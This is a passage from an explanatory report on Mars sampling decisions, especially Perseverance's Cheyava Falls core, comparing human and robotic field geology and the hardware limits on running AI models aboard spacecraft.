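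JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Scientists Find Intriguing Mars Rock* (2024), published four days after the drilling, gives the reasons for taking the core. SHERLOC had detected organic compounds, PIXL had found iron and phosphate in the dark rims, and white veins of calcium sulfate showed that water had passed through the rock. But the team could not tell how the rock formed or whether nearby rocks had heated it. Ken Farley, then the project scientist, thought Perseverance had "nothing more to give" scientifically. The uncertainty strengthened the case for drilling, because laboratories on Earth could make measurements the rover could not.

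The team drilled before it had its strongest organic signal. SHERLOC recorded that signal two sols later, on sol 1217, at Apollo Temple, an abraded patch on the same block.

### Why the choice of a core is hard to delegate

Perseverance left Earth with 43 sample tubes, five of them for detecting contamination. The other 38 can each hold a core 1.3 centimetres wide and up to 7.6 centimetres long. By September 2025, the rover had collected 27 rock cores. A tube used on one rock can't be used on a later, possibly better one.

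A computer can handle part of this problem. Suppose a rover has one tube left, each rock has a score between 0 and 1, every score is equally likely, and the rover cannot go back. With one stop left, it can expect a score of 0.5. If V is the score it can expect with a certain number of stops left, one extra stop raises this to

(1 + V²) / 2

The rover drills if the rock at its current stop scores above V, the expected score from the remaining stops, and otherwise moves on. V is 0.50 with one stop remaining, 0.63 with two, 0.70 with three, 0.74 with four and 0.78 with five. The rover should therefore use its last tube on a rock scoring 0.7 if two stops remain after it, but not if four remain.

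Samples are hard to score in advance because nobody knows what the next outcrop will contain. Nobody had rated spotted mudstone, for example, before the rover found some. A core's value also depends on the other cores collected, so a second core from the same mudstone would add less than the first. *Sampling Mars* (Herd, 2025) describes the aim as a collection worth returning to Earth, with rocks of different ages from different environments.

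Drilling also destroys evidence. The core came from roughly the spot the instruments had studied at Cheyava Falls, so nobody can scan that surface again. Wang and colleagues note that a sample's location and surroundings are part of the evidence. At Cheyava Falls, for example, the layers lie at an angle to those nearby, which suggests the block has moved. Laboratory scientists could not learn this from the core alone. The Planetary Data System's *Mars 2020 Sample Dossier* (2023) therefore records the position and appearance of each drilled target before and after drilling, along with its geological setting.

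Coring the wrong rock is a more serious mistake than a bad choice by AEGIS or PIXL, which wastes only a little time. The core permanently uses up a sample tube, and the rover may never pass the better rock again.

### Sampling the Moon and two asteroids

People can guide sampling on the Moon almost directly because the signal delay is short. China's Chang'e-5 landed in Oceanus Procellarum on 1 December 2020. Engineers used its pictures to build a copy of the landing site in a laboratory, where they rehearsed the work before sending commands. In about 19 hours, the lander drilled a core and scooped up soil from several places. The drill reached a depth of only about one metre instead of the planned two, but the mission still brought home 1.73 kilograms of samples. Researchers dated the lava in laboratories to about 2 billion years ago, far more precisely than they could by counting craters.

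At an asteroid, the signal delay is too long for people to control the moment of contact. Japan's Hayabusa2 took its first sample from the asteroid Ryugu in February 2019, when signals took about 19 minutes to reach it. The surface had so many boulders that the team postponed the landing by several months to find a safe site, and chose one about six metres across. The spacecraft made the final descent by itself, using a reflective marker it had dropped earlier. It touched the surface, fired a small metal bullet to throw up material, and left. The team later sent the spacecraft down again, near a crater it had blasted, to collect material from below the surface.

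NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft sampled the asteroid Bennu in October 2020. It navigated by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the surface, and would have backed away if its predicted contact point had been marked as dangerous on its onboard hazard map. It touched Bennu for about six seconds and stirred up material with a burst of gas.

Pictures then showed that stones had wedged the collector's lid open and some of the sample was escaping. People on Earth cancelled a planned measurement of the sample's mass because it would have shaken out more, and they had the spacecraft stow the collector early. The capsule landed in September 2023 with 121.6 grams of material.

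Both asteroid missions let the spacecraft control contact with the asteroid, a short event that engineers could describe in advance by position, speed and hazards. Teams had already spent months choosing the site. Perseverance also drills and seals a core by itself, but there was no urgency at Cheyava Falls, so the rover could wait for people to decide whether the rock was worth using a sample tube on.

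### What the spots are made of

The rock has dark specks 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres across, called "poppy seeds", and "leopard spots" up to a millimetre across, with dark rims and pale centres. Neither kind is concentrated in layers, as grains settling in water might be, so Hurowitz and colleagues conclude that both formed inside the mud after it was laid down.

The specks and rims contain iron and phosphorus in a ratio of about three to two, which fits vivianite, an iron phosphate with the formula Fe₃(PO₄)₂·8H₂O. PIXL's X-ray spot is about as wide as a poppy seed, so most readings mix the mineral with mud. The scientists plotted many readings and extended the trend to estimate the composition of the pure mineral. Several related minerals have the same ratio, and some of them also match the colours.

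The centres of the leopard spots contain iron, sulfur, nickel and zinc. The scientists think the mineral is greigite, an iron sulfide with the formula Fe₃S₄. Much of the evidence comes from a chemically similar patch at Apollo Temple, about a millimetre wide, with an iron-to-sulfur ratio close to three to four. The evidence for greigite in the spots is therefore less direct than the evidence for the iron phosphate.

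A simple calculation tests whether the phosphorus came from outside. In the supplement to the study, Hurowitz and colleagues compare Walhalla Glades with Mount Spoonhead, a rock across the valley that has no specks. In Walhalla Glades, specks account for 7% of the readings and average 3.3% phosphorus oxide. The other 93% average 0.8%. The overall amount is

0.93 × 0.8% + 0.07 × 3.3% ≈ 1.0%

Mount Spoonhead contains 0.8%. Each figure is uncertain by 0.2 percentage points, so the two agree, and the mud could have supplied the phosphorus in the specks. The comparison assumes the two rocks started out alike.

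SHERLOC identifies organic matter by a peak called the G band in the laser light that a target scatters. The instrument's own window produces a small signal in the same part of the spectrum, which the scientists had to allow for. At Malgosa Crest, a rock across the valley, SHERLOC was in better focus and detected no peak, which makes it less likely that the instrument produced the peaks at Bright Angel.

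Of the four rocks, Apollo Temple had the strongest organic signal, was the least red and had the most iron that could belong to vivianite and greigite. Malgosa Crest had no organic signal, was the reddest and had the least of these minerals. The other two fell between them. This pattern suggests that the organic matter took part in the reactions that formed the minerals, though four rocks are a small sample.

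### Explanations that do not need life

In the reactions at Cheyava Falls, iron in the red mud gained electrons and became the form found in vivianite, and sulfate gained electrons and became sulfide. Organic matter could have supplied the electrons. Many microbes on Earth get their energy by driving such reactions, but the reactions can also happen without life.

Hurowitz and colleagues began with the assumption that life was not involved and examined how the minerals could have formed.

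| Explanation | What it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Organic matter reacted with sulfate in hot rock | At least 150 to 200°C for a reasonable speed | No clear sign of heating; burial alone would have needed a depth of about 5 km |
| Sulfide came from hot rock or magma elsewhere | A distant source, and a route to the cool mud | No such source in the areas the rover had explored before |
| Dissolved iron reacted with pyrite, another iron sulfide | Grains of pyrite and acidic water | Neither appears to have been present |
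| Organic compounds changed the iron at low temperature | The right compounds | Possible, but nobody knows which compounds the rock contains |

The last explanation works in laboratories at 10 to 80°C, so it is a serious alternative to life as the source of the iron phosphate. It does not explain the iron sulfide, greigite, because organic matter reacts with sulfate extremely slowly in cool conditions. The case for life therefore depends heavily on greigite, which was identified less directly than the iron phosphate.

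Findings since July 2024 have weakened the case that heat caused the spots. The team had found crystals of olivine, a mineral that forms from magma, in the white veins, which suggested that very hot fluid might have carried in both the olivine and the sulfate and caused the spots. Heated mudstone might recrystallise, but PIXL later showed that the mudstone touching olivine grains had not. The scientists now think the olivine washed in as sand. In National Geographic's *This is the best evidence yet for ancient life on Mars*, Michael Tice of the rover team adds that a lava flow would have produced spots in a single layer, whereas the core has them in several.

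### Objections to a biological reading

Chemistry cannot show whether life made the spots, because living and non-living processes can start with the same ingredients and end with the same minerals. In Scientific American's *Can Labs on Earth Solve the Mystery of Mars’s Most Exciting Rock?*, Cable describes the reaction as essentially the same either way. Supporters of a biological origin reply that the two processes differ in speed. Tice estimates that the reaction might take millions of years without life, whereas microbes can drive it quickly in cool mud. The spots seem to have formed soon after the mud settled. This argument depends on how strong the evidence is that the spots formed early and without heat.

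The order of the reactions is also odd. Microbes get more energy from iron than from sulfate, so they should use up the iron first, yet plenty of red iron remains in the rock. Hurowitz and colleagues suggest that microbes at the centre of each spot exhausted the available iron and then turned to sulfate. That would fit the sulfide found at the centres, but researchers have not yet tested the idea.

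Similar spots on Earth are an uncertain guide too. Geologists disagree about whether microbes make the pale "reduction spots" in ancient red rocks, and one study describes how bleached spots can form without microbes. David Flannery, an astrobiologist on the rover team, says scientists have studied reduction spots surprisingly little.

Vivianite by itself does not indicate life either. *Fe-phosphates in Jezero Crater as evidence for an ancient habitable environment* (2025) treats iron phosphates elsewhere in the crater as signs that microbes could have lived there, which is a weaker claim than saying they did. The organic matter could have arrived in meteorites or cosmic dust, or formed on Mars without life.

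Researchers organised by JPL plan to grow the spots in artificial mudstone, using microbes in some samples and sterilising others with hundreds of hours of dry heat. They expect to produce spots both ways, but under very different conditions. Comparing those conditions with the evidence from Bright Angel would show which explanation is more likely, but could not prove that life existed on Mars.

### The Confidence of Life Detection scale

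NASA scientists proposed the Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale in 2021 to describe how far a claim has progressed. Its seven steps are:

1. Detect a possible signal of life.
2. Rule out contamination.
3. Show that life could produce the signal in that environment.
4. Show that all known non-biological sources are implausible there.
5. Find a second, independent signal of life.
6. Rule out other explanations that scientists propose after the announcement.
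7. Confirm the finding with independent observations of behaviour that life there should show.

JPL placed Cheyava Falls at step one of the scale in July 2024. JPL's *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025) describes the scale but does not assign Cheyava Falls a higher step.

The 2025 analysis contains evidence relevant to step two, from the check at Malgosa Crest, and to step three, since microbes produce vivianite and greigite in Earth's sediments. But the finding clearly falls short of step four. Katie Stack Morgan, the rover's project scientist, says the analysis makes non-biological explanations less likely, but "we cannot rule them out".

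### Life in the Atacama

Surveys in Chile's Atacama Desert show how much work it takes to confirm a possible sign of life, even on a planet full of life. In 2004 and 2005, the Life in the Atacama project sent Zoë, the rover that later tested hypothesis maps in Arizona and Utah, across some of the driest ground on Earth. Zoë sprayed soil and rocks with dyes that glow when they attach to DNA, proteins, fats or carbohydrates. Its camera could also detect the natural glow of chlorophyll.

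Scientists in Pittsburgh directed the rover Zoë and interpreted its data without seeing the desert in person. Zoë found signals from chlorophyll, DNA and protein, and its pictures showed what looked like lichen. Researchers examined samples in a laboratory and confirmed that they contained living things. Together, the signals were convincing partly because scientists already knew what life on Earth is made of.

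On Mars, a similar glow would be much weaker evidence, because some minerals also glow. SuperCam detected a strong glow at Apollo Temple, but Hurowitz and colleagues say only that it is consistent with organic matter. A dye chosen to find DNA might also miss life that uses a different molecule.

Zoë returned to the desert in 2013 with a drill that could reach about 80 centimetres. Laboratory analysis of DNA from its samples showed that microbes were patchy underground, so one empty sample was little evidence that the soil nearby was empty too. A robot could work perfectly, collect soil from a promising place and still miss life that was present.

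### Bringing the core to Earth

Laboratories could identify the organic molecules in the Cheyava Falls core, date the dark rims and estimate the temperature at which some of the minerals formed. A low temperature would weaken the explanation that heat, rather than life, produced those minerals, and the molecules' structure might indicate whether life made them.

No mission is confirmed to bring the core to Earth. NASA and the European Space Agency planned to collect Perseverance's tubes through a programme called Mars Sample Return, but it fell years behind schedule and went billions of dollars over budget. In late 2025, Scientific American reported that the samples would not arrive before 2040 even if the programme went ahead. In January 2026, the US Congress passed a budget that did not support the programme in its existing form. China plans to return samples from a different site on Mars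 with Tianwen-3, due to launch in about 2028.

### Steps a machine could take

Software could already take over some of the work at Cheyava Falls. A novelty detector might have flagged the spots in a close-up, and PIXL's adaptive rules can make the instrument measure phosphates for longer. A rover could also follow a rule to stay put and alert Earth whenever it found organic matter and unusual minerals together. A false alarm would delay the rover somewhat but would not use up a sample tube.

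Weighing the explanations is harder to automate, because leaving one out can change the answer completely. Suppose software gives three explanations for the spots these invented starting probabilities: 10% for microbes, 50% for heat and 40% for organic chemistry at low temperature. The rover then finds no sign of heating. That result is certain under the first and third explanations but has only a 5% chance if heat caused the spots. By Bayes' rule, the probability of microbes becomes

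0.10 / (0.10 + 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.40) = 19%

If nobody had listed low-temperature chemistry, the same calculation would give

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.50 × 0.05) = 80%

The measurement is the same in both cases. The software would report probable life because of a gap in its list, much as Zoë's software favoured hot water in Arizona because of a gap in its mineral table. The CoLD scale includes step six because scientists expect such gaps.

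The Perseverance team had to add to its list of possible explanations as it studied the rock Cheyava Falls. Nobody had an explanation ready for leopard spots on Mars, and the scientists thought of hot fluid after unexpectedly finding olivine. A current AI model might suggest several of the same explanations, since studies of similar spots on Earth have been published. Cheyava Falls is no longer a fair test of this, because newer models may have been trained on the published analysis. A better test would be to give a model the data from the next strange rock before the scientists have explained it, and record its suggestions.

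Letting a machine make the final decision to drill would have saved little time at Cheyava Falls. Perseverance collected the core 27 sols after its first close-up of the rock, and it spent many of those sols making measurements that a machine would also have needed to decide.

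## How robots compare with human geologists in the field

Astronauts have worked much faster than Perseverance did at Cheyava Falls. In December 1972, two Apollo 17 astronauts found unexpected orange soil on the Moon, dug a trench across it and took a core, all in 34 minutes. Supporters of crewed missions use comparisons like this to argue that astronauts are hundreds or thousands of times more productive than rovers. Astronauts have a large advantage, but the highest estimates compare them with the Mars rovers of the 2000s and reflect faster vehicles and returned samples as well as human judgement.

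### Crawford's case for sending people

Ian Crawford (2012), a planetary scientist at Birkbeck College, London, set out to disprove the common view that robots explore planets more efficiently than people. He compared the six Apollo landings with robotic missions, including the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity.

The crew of Apollo 17 covered 35.7 kilometres in three days, while the Mars rover Opportunity took eight years to cover 34.4. The Apollo astronauts brought home 382 kilograms of samples from more than 2,000 places on the Moon. Three Soviet robotic landers, Luna 16, 20 and 24, returned 0.32 kilograms from three places. No mission has brought anything back from Mars.

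Crawford also counted the scientific papers based on each set of missions and divided each total by the days spent on the surface. By this measure, Apollo was more than 1,000 times as productive as Spirit and Opportunity.

Steve Squyres, the lead scientist for those two rovers, had made a similar estimate in a 2005 book, writing that a human explorer could do most of a rover's work for a "perfect sol" in less than a minute. A sol has about 1,480 minutes, so Crawford puts the ratio at about 1,500, but he notes that Squyres's estimate was an informed opinion, not a measurement.

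### The orange soil

Apollo 17 is the best-known example of what a trained observer can add, because its crew included Harrison Schmitt, the only professional geologist to walk on the Moon. According to the Apollo Lunar Surface Journal, an annotated record of the landings, Schmitt and the mission's commander, Eugene Cernan, had stopped at Shorty, a dark crater that some scientists hoped was a volcanic vent, when Schmitt noticed that the soil under his boots was orange.

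At an earlier stop, spots of colour on the ground had turned out to be sunlight reflected from gold foil on the astronauts' vehicle. So Schmitt first checked for reflections, and Cernan raised his visor to make sure it wasn't affecting the colour. Schmitt then dug a trench across the orange band. The soil was deep red in the middle and faded to orange at the edge.

While the astronauts took samples, scientists in Houston discussed what to do next. On Earth, volcanic steam can rust the iron in soil and turn it orange, so the scientists first asked for a sample in an airtight can, in case the soil still held some gas. They then asked for a core instead. Schmitt thought a thinner part of the deposit might show the layers better, but the scientists wanted the core from the orange band. When the astronauts pulled it out, the soil at the bottom was black.

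Laboratory work later showed that both colours came from tiny beads of volcanic glass that had cooled at different rates. Lava fountains had produced the beads billions of years ago, and the impact that made Shorty dug them up. The early idea of rust, which Time's *Apollo 17* gave as the reason for the geologists' excitement, was wrong.

Within minutes, Schmitt noticed the soil, ruled out a false alarm and chose a good way to expose the deposit. But the explanation of the deposit came from laboratories, as it may for Cheyava Falls. It is also hard to compare their speed fairly, because Perseverance spent much of its time at Cheyava Falls on measurements that the astronauts left to scientists on Earth.

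The physicist Chad Orzel objects that the orange soil shows only that people could do better than Apollo-era robots. Working from Earth, Curiosity's scientists did notice the silica at Marias Pass, but only after the rover had driven past it.

### What the large numbers include

Most of Apollo's advantage in papers per day comes from the shortness of the missions. The astronauts spent a total of 12.5 days on the Moon, including time resting in the lander. Spirit and Opportunity had worked for 5,162 days by the end of 2011. The ratio between these times is

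5,162 / 12.5 ≈ 413

Apollo needed only about 2.4 times as many papers as the two rovers to reach a ratio of 1,000 papers per day. A rover that survives for another year can score lower on this measure even if it makes new discoveries.

Apollo's papers also depend heavily on the samples, which scientists had been studying for 40 years by the time of Crawford's count. The Luna landers came second to Apollo in total papers, although they had returned less than a third of a kilogram, with no person there to choose it. Crawford takes this as evidence of how much samples matter, and argues that crews will always bring back more of them, and in greater variety. His argument is strong support for spacecraft that can carry a lot of rock back to Earth, but weaker evidence about human judgement. China's robotic Chang'e-5 mission brought back 1.73 kilograms in 2020, more than five times as much as the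 three Luna landers together.

Newer rovers have narrowed the gap in distance travelled. The table uses Crawford's figures for Apollo 17 and Opportunity and adds figures for Perseverance up to its distance record in October 2026.

| Mission | Distance | Time | Average per day | Apollo 17's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 17 | 35.7 km | 3 days | 11.9 km | – |
| Opportunity, first eight years | 34.4 km | 8 years | 12 m | About 1,000 times |
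| Perseverance, to October 2026 | 45.2 km | 5.6 years | 22 m | About 540 times |
| Perseverance, longest drive | 412 m | 1 sol | 412 m | About 29 times |

Perseverance has roughly halved Apollo's advantage on average and cut it much further on its best sol. If it always drove as far as it did that sol, it would cover Apollo 17's distance in 87 sols. It normally covers much less because it stops to study and drill rocks. At its average speed under AutoNav, it would take only about 14 minutes to drive 22 metres. Most of the astronauts' speed came from their vehicle, which they drove at about eight kilometres an hour, but a person had to steer it around the rocks.

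Squyres's estimate also depends on the kind of work. Engineers typically sent Spirit and Opportunity commands once per sol, according to JPL's Jeffrey Biesiadecki, so a person who could react at once would have been much faster at walking up to a rock and looking at it. But some measurements would take a person just as long. A typical PIXL scan, for example, would still take an astronaut about ten hours.

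### Field tests on Earth

A test in the Canadian Arctic gave a lower estimate than Crawford's or Squyres's. *Evaluation of human vs. teleoperated robotic performance in field geology tasks*, by Glass, Briggs and colleagues, describes how a rover and geologists in spacesuits carried out exploration tasks at Haughton Crater in July 2002. People controlled the rover from NASA's Ames Research Center in California, and it simulated the abilities that engineers then expected rovers to have in 2015. The early results implied that people would be 10 to 100 times as productive per hour as future robots controlled from Earth.

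Crawford argues that the gap would be larger on Mars, because the operators in California could respond to the rover in real time. This argument is fair for a rover that waits for instructions, but it applies less to one that can choose its own path and aim its own laser while people are out of contact. A ratio from 2002 is therefore a poor guide to current rovers. The Space Review's *Giving future human space explorers the credit they're due* gives a higher estimate, suggesting that people could do a rover's science thousands of times faster. It cites Mars simulations by the Mars Society, which campaigns for crewed missions.

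Speed is easier to measure than the accuracy of a remote team's conclusions. No geologist can go to Mars to check the rover teams' work, so researchers have asked people on Earth to act as rovers, as AAS Nova's *Identifying Rocks* (2022) explains. The "rover" goes where a science team sends it and collects only the kinds of data a real rover could. Another team then studies the same place in the usual way, and the researchers compare the results.

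In *Testing Mars-inspired operational strategies for semi-autonomous rovers on the Moon* (2011), Yingst, Cohen and colleagues used this design at Cerro de Santa Clara in New Mexico, which has both volcanic and sedimentary rocks. The science team divided its work into "days" and requested observations in the same order as the Spirit and Opportunity teams. The researchers took wide views and close-ups with an ordinary digital camera and collected mineral data from samples. A later test in Utah used two teams in the same way to study whether layered rocks had once been habitable. The results suggested that a rover might save time by looking over a whole site before returning to the best targets.

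These tests largely remove the robot's physical limits. In Gustavus Adolphus College's *My Life as a Martian Rover*, a participant recalls going up and down slopes that a real rover would usually avoid. Differences between the teams' conclusions should therefore come mainly from their data and how they worked, whereas the Haughton ratio also reflects how slowly the robot moved.

In Zoë's trial in Utah, the remote scientists recognised the sediment but also inferred hot-water alteration that the geologist on the ground did not report. A trial at one site can't show how often such mistakes occur.

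Another test, with no geologist on site, compared two ways of using a four-legged robot to examine rocks with a microscopic camera and a spectrometer. Universal-Sci's *how this robot could accelerate the search for life* reports that the robot took 12 to 23 minutes to study several targets with limited supervision, and 41 minutes to study a single target when scientists guided it closely. With limited supervision, it still identified the kinds of rock the researchers were looking for. As in Zoë's trial, much of the time saved may have come from not waiting for instructions.

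### A person on site, a team on Earth and an onboard program

People make most of the scientific decisions in both human and robotic missions. It is therefore more useful to compare three places where a decision can be made than to compare humans with robots.

| | Person on site | Team on Earth | Onboard program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual time from observation to next action on Mars | Seconds to minutes | One command cycle or more | Seconds to minutes |
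| Response to something unexpected | Can recognise it and change the plan | Can recognise it if the data reach Earth | Can respond only within the rules and abilities it has been given |
| Means of investigation | Hands, tools and portable instruments | The rover's instruments | The rover's instruments |
| Main limit | Life support and time outside | Delay and limited data | Limited understanding of the evidence |

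At Shorty, Apollo combined the first two. Schmitt recognised the soil and dug the trench, while the scientists in Houston had time to discuss what to sample. This worked because signals reach the Moon almost at once. When Mars is farthest away, a question and its answer would take 44 minutes, longer than the stop at Shorty. Astronauts on Mars would have to choose the core themselves or spend more time at the site.

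Unlike a single astronaut, a team on Earth can spend days comparing a spectrum with earlier ones, and its specialists can challenge one another's explanations. A geologist on Mars would notice and act on a find without the delay, but many of the hardest questions would still go to laboratories and experts on Earth.

### Cost and risk

Crawford estimates that Apollo cost about $175 billion in 2011 money, 70 times as much as Curiosity. Since Apollo visited six places, it was only about 12 times as expensive per place. Crawford estimates that crewed missions are 100 to 1,000 times as efficient as robotic ones and concludes that people are worth the extra money. With the Haughton estimate of 10 to 100 times, the benefit could be smaller than the cost. Whether people are worth the money also depends on the price of a crewed Mars mission, which Crawford thinks will probably be higher than Apollo's.

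Crawford's other argument about cost is that governments send people into space mainly for political and economic reasons. Adding science to Apollo cost about $2.1 billion, or 1.2% of the total, which is less than Curiosity cost. This is a good reason for scientists to join a crewed programme that a government has already decided to pay for, but it does not show that science alone would justify starting one.

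Crawford also doubts that better software will make robots cheap. A very intelligent rover is of little use if it is so small that a brick-sized rock can stop it, and rovers have become larger and more expensive as scientists have asked more of them. Software cannot let a rover climb over larger rocks or drill deeper than its hardware allows. But once a rover has the expensive hardware, including good instruments, programs such as AEGIS let it use more of its time.

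In Discover's *Are Humans or Robots Better Fit for Exploring Space?*, Howard McCurdy, a scholar of space policy, compares robots to the tortoise that beats the hare by never stopping. Antonelli, who works on crewed missions at Lockheed Martin, replies that people can react in real time. He gives the example of the Apollo 15 crew, who wanted to examine a rock and were told not to. They stopped anyway, pretended that a seatbelt had come undone, and collected it. The crew got the rock by disobeying, so the story also shows that managers have less control over a mission when people are on site.

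The risks are much greater with a crew. Estimates of an astronaut's total radiation dose on a Mars mission range from about 685 to more than 1,700 millisieverts, all above NASA's career limit of 600, according to the US National Academies' *A Science Strategy for the Human Exploration of Mars* (2026). Most of that dose would come from the journey. Astronauts could also contaminate the places where scientists want to look for living things. Current international guidelines protect such places from both robots and people, and would probably forbid many of the activities that the strategy proposes.

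### The National Academies' plan for people, robots and AI

NASA commissioned a strategy to decide what science astronauts should do on their first three landings on Mars. The committee that wrote it published it on 9 December 2025, according to Astronomy's *What will a human mission to Mars look like?* (2025), and made the search for life and habitable conditions its first priority. The committee assumed that engineers would solve problems such as landing and life support. It did not weigh crewed missions against robotic ones, but it did state that robots either cannot do some complicated scientific tasks or do them far less well than people.

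The committee expects astronauts to spend only about 20% of each sol on science, or roughly five hours, because they must also eat, sleep and maintain their equipment. The Haughton ratio covers only hours spent exploring. If a person were 100 times as productive as a robot in those hours, they would be 20 times as productive over a whole sol as a robot that worked throughout it. The person's advantage over Perseverance would be greater, because the rover has to be in sleep mode for much of the sol.

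The committee proposes "human–agent teaming", in which people work with software and robots towards a shared goal. It distinguishes this from autonomy, in which machines work independently of the crew's decisions. Machines would take over routine work such as processing samples and analysing data, giving astronauts more time for field geology and for revising their hypotheses when they found something new. The National Academies recommends that NASA hold regular meetings to decide which tasks suit people and which suit machines, and how the two should communicate and make decisions.

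The committee expects AI to perform worse at first on Mars than it did in training. Machine learning needs realistic examples, but for many tasks in a crewed mission, those may not exist until the mission begins. Engineers might therefore have to test and retrain the software after it arrives. According to an appendix, this would affect only some kinds of machine learning, and a system that can adapt to new conditions may become more reliable as a result.

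Robots could also survey the landing area before the crew arrived and continue exploring after it left. The committee still wants every crewed mission to bring samples home, probably tens of kilograms each time, because it expects laboratories on Earth to remain far more capable than anything on Mars for the rest of the century. It also wants a laboratory on Mars so astronauts can test samples and choose the best ones to return.

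In summer 2025, ESA and the German Aerospace Center tested part of this approach by having the astronaut Jonny Kim, aboard the International Space Station, control robots in a simulated Martian landscape in Germany. A four-legged robot found its own way across the ground to collect sample containers, while Kim guided a humanoid robot with a mix of direct control and prepared commands. In another exercise, a robot dog's leg appeared to fail, and Kim had to retrain it to walk before it could enter a cave. The experiment tested how well an astronaut could delegate physical tasks and deal with a fault, but not whether the robots could decide which samples were worth collecting.

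The National Academies appendix suggests that astronauts could eventually train humanoid robots on Mars to do jobs that are hard to simulate on Earth. Engineers would use the results to improve the robots' software, and the robots could continue some of the work after the crew leaves.

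## What it would take for machines to replace the science team

An AI that did the science team's work could run on Earth or on the spacecraft. On Earth, it could use existing computers, and engineers could check its plans as they do now, but the signal delay would remain. On the spacecraft, it could act at once, but it would have to run on a slow processor with little power. Nobody has yet shown that AI in either place can interpret an unfamiliar site as well as a team of scientists.

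### AI on Earth

The two drives that Claude planned in December 2025 required no new hardware or software on the rover. An AI doing the science team's work from Earth would not need any either. It would study the same images and spectra as the team, choose targets and write the plan. The team could compare the AI's plans with its own for months before relying on them.

On Mars, the clearest benefit would be planning at any hour. Gaines estimates that people working normal hours would plan 33 to 50 of every 100 sols without the latest data. An AI that needed only minutes to plan could in principle use the latest data for nearly every sol. The rover would still have to wait for relay passes, and engineers would still have to check the commands.

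AI on Earth would also be easier to keep up to date, because engineers can send new software to a spacecraft but not a new processor. Dragonfly's processor will be at least six years old when the aircraft reaches Titan in 2034. A team on Earth could use the best model available that year.

### Flight computers and the size of a model

Spacecraft use old types of processor because radiation can corrupt newer ones. Perseverance's main computer, a RAD750, runs at up to 200 megahertz and has 256 megabytes of memory (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement*).

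A language model's memory needs depend mainly on its number of parameters and how many bits the computer uses to store each one:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits. Compressing parameters to 4 bits reduces the memory they need to a quarter. The table applies the formula to four model sizes at 4 bits.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Compared with the RAD750's memory |
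|---|---|---|---|
| Model tested on the International Space Station | 1.54 billion | 0.8 GB | 3 times |
| Qwen3.8-27B, tested in MineralExp | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 53 times |
| Largest model tested in *AstroMind* | 32 billion | 16 GB | 63 times |
| Model used by SpaceMind, a satellite-servicing system tested on the ground | 235 billion | 118 GB | 460 times |

Real files are somewhat larger because developers usually leave some parts of a model uncompressed. *AstroMind* (2026), a test of models that interpret spacecraft behaviour, treats 32 billion parameters as a practical upper limit for compact computers in orbit, but does not claim that a model of that size is ready to fly. The companies behind Claude, GPT and Gemini do not publish the sizes of their best models.

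Speed is as serious a problem as memory. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes, so a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 54 billion operations per token. If a 200-megahertz processor completed one operation per cycle and had enough memory, each token would take about 270 seconds, and a 1,000-token answer would take about three days.

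NASA's planned successor to its current flight computers is the High Performance Spaceflight Computing processor, which Microchip is building. JPL's *Hello Universe* (2026) reports that NASA asked for up to 100 times the capacity of current flight computers, and that early tests indicate 500 times the performance. If a language model got that 500-fold speed-up, a 1,000-token answer would take nine minutes. Models that reason through hard problems may generate 20,000 tokens, which would take three hours. These are rough estimates, and moving the model's parameters in and out of memory could add to the times.

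The new chip must still qualify for flight, as Space Daily's *A NASA processor now being tested at JPL* reported in August 2026. By late October, Microchip had tested the chip to a radiation dose of 200 kilorads, twice its official rating, according to EconoTimes' *Microchip Reports 200-krad TID Result for Spaceflight Processor*.

Faster chips already exist for some missions. James (2026) reports in *Intel's new space-grade Starfire chip is a Panther Lake SoC* that Starfire, designed for the US government, can perform up to 75 trillion operations a second. A satellite has run Google's Gemma model on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. The 1.54-billion-parameter model in the table ran on the outside of the space station on an ordinary processor without a graphics chip, and took between 40 seconds and more than eight minutes to respond.

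Power limits these options. Even a modest data-centre processor, Nvidia's T4, can draw 70 watts, while a standard nanosatellite has 10 to 30 watts for all its systems, according to *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026). Perseverance already uses more power when awake than its generator supplies, so a long calculation would take energy from driving or measuring. Small networks with one fixed job need much less power. *Evaluating Four FPGA-accelerated Space Use Cases based on Neural Network Algorithms* (2026) reports that some use only 1.5 watts on specially configured chips.

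Rovers may first carry more powerful computers on the Moon. Lunar Outpost plans to use Nvidia's Jetson modules to control the laser scanner on its next rover, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia signs deal to deploy edge AI on future Moon missions*. Another rover, FLIP, is due to carry Hewlett Packard Enterprise's Spaceborne Computer 4, according to ServeTheHome. FLIP's maker, Astrolab (2026), gave a launch date of late 2026.

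### A compressed model may behave differently

Engineers would test a large model on Earth and then compress it for the spacecraft, but compression can change its answers. Deng and colleagues measure the change by comparing the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the original model's probabilities, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the compressed model's, the difference is

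D = p₁ ln(p₁ / q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂ / q₂) + …

Suppose the original model gives "wait for Earth" a probability of 90% and "drive on" 10%, while the compressed model gives them 80% and 20%. The difference is 0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.2), or about 0.037. It would be zero if both models gave the same probabilities.

The researchers divided each model into about 200 parts and chose among three compression methods for each part, keeping a change only if it reduced D. On three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the combined versions predicted text better than any single-method version. The researchers used general text and ran the models on Earth. A low average for ordinary text could also hide a large change in a rare situation, such as a decision about whether to drill an unusual rock.

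### Where waiting for Earth costs most

How much a mission loses by waiting depends less on distance than on how the delay compares with the length of the mission and the speed of events. The table compares four destinations. NASA has not approved a Europa lander, but its 2016 study of one called for at least 20 days of battery-powered work on the surface.

| Destination | Signal there and back | Time for surface work | Cost of waiting |
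|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Under 3 seconds | Days to years | Very low |
| Mars | Up to 44 minutes | Years | Moderate, often one sol per decision |
| Titan, with Dragonfly | 2 to 3 hours | More than 3 years | Low for most science decisions |
| Europa | 1 to 2 hours | About 20 days | High |

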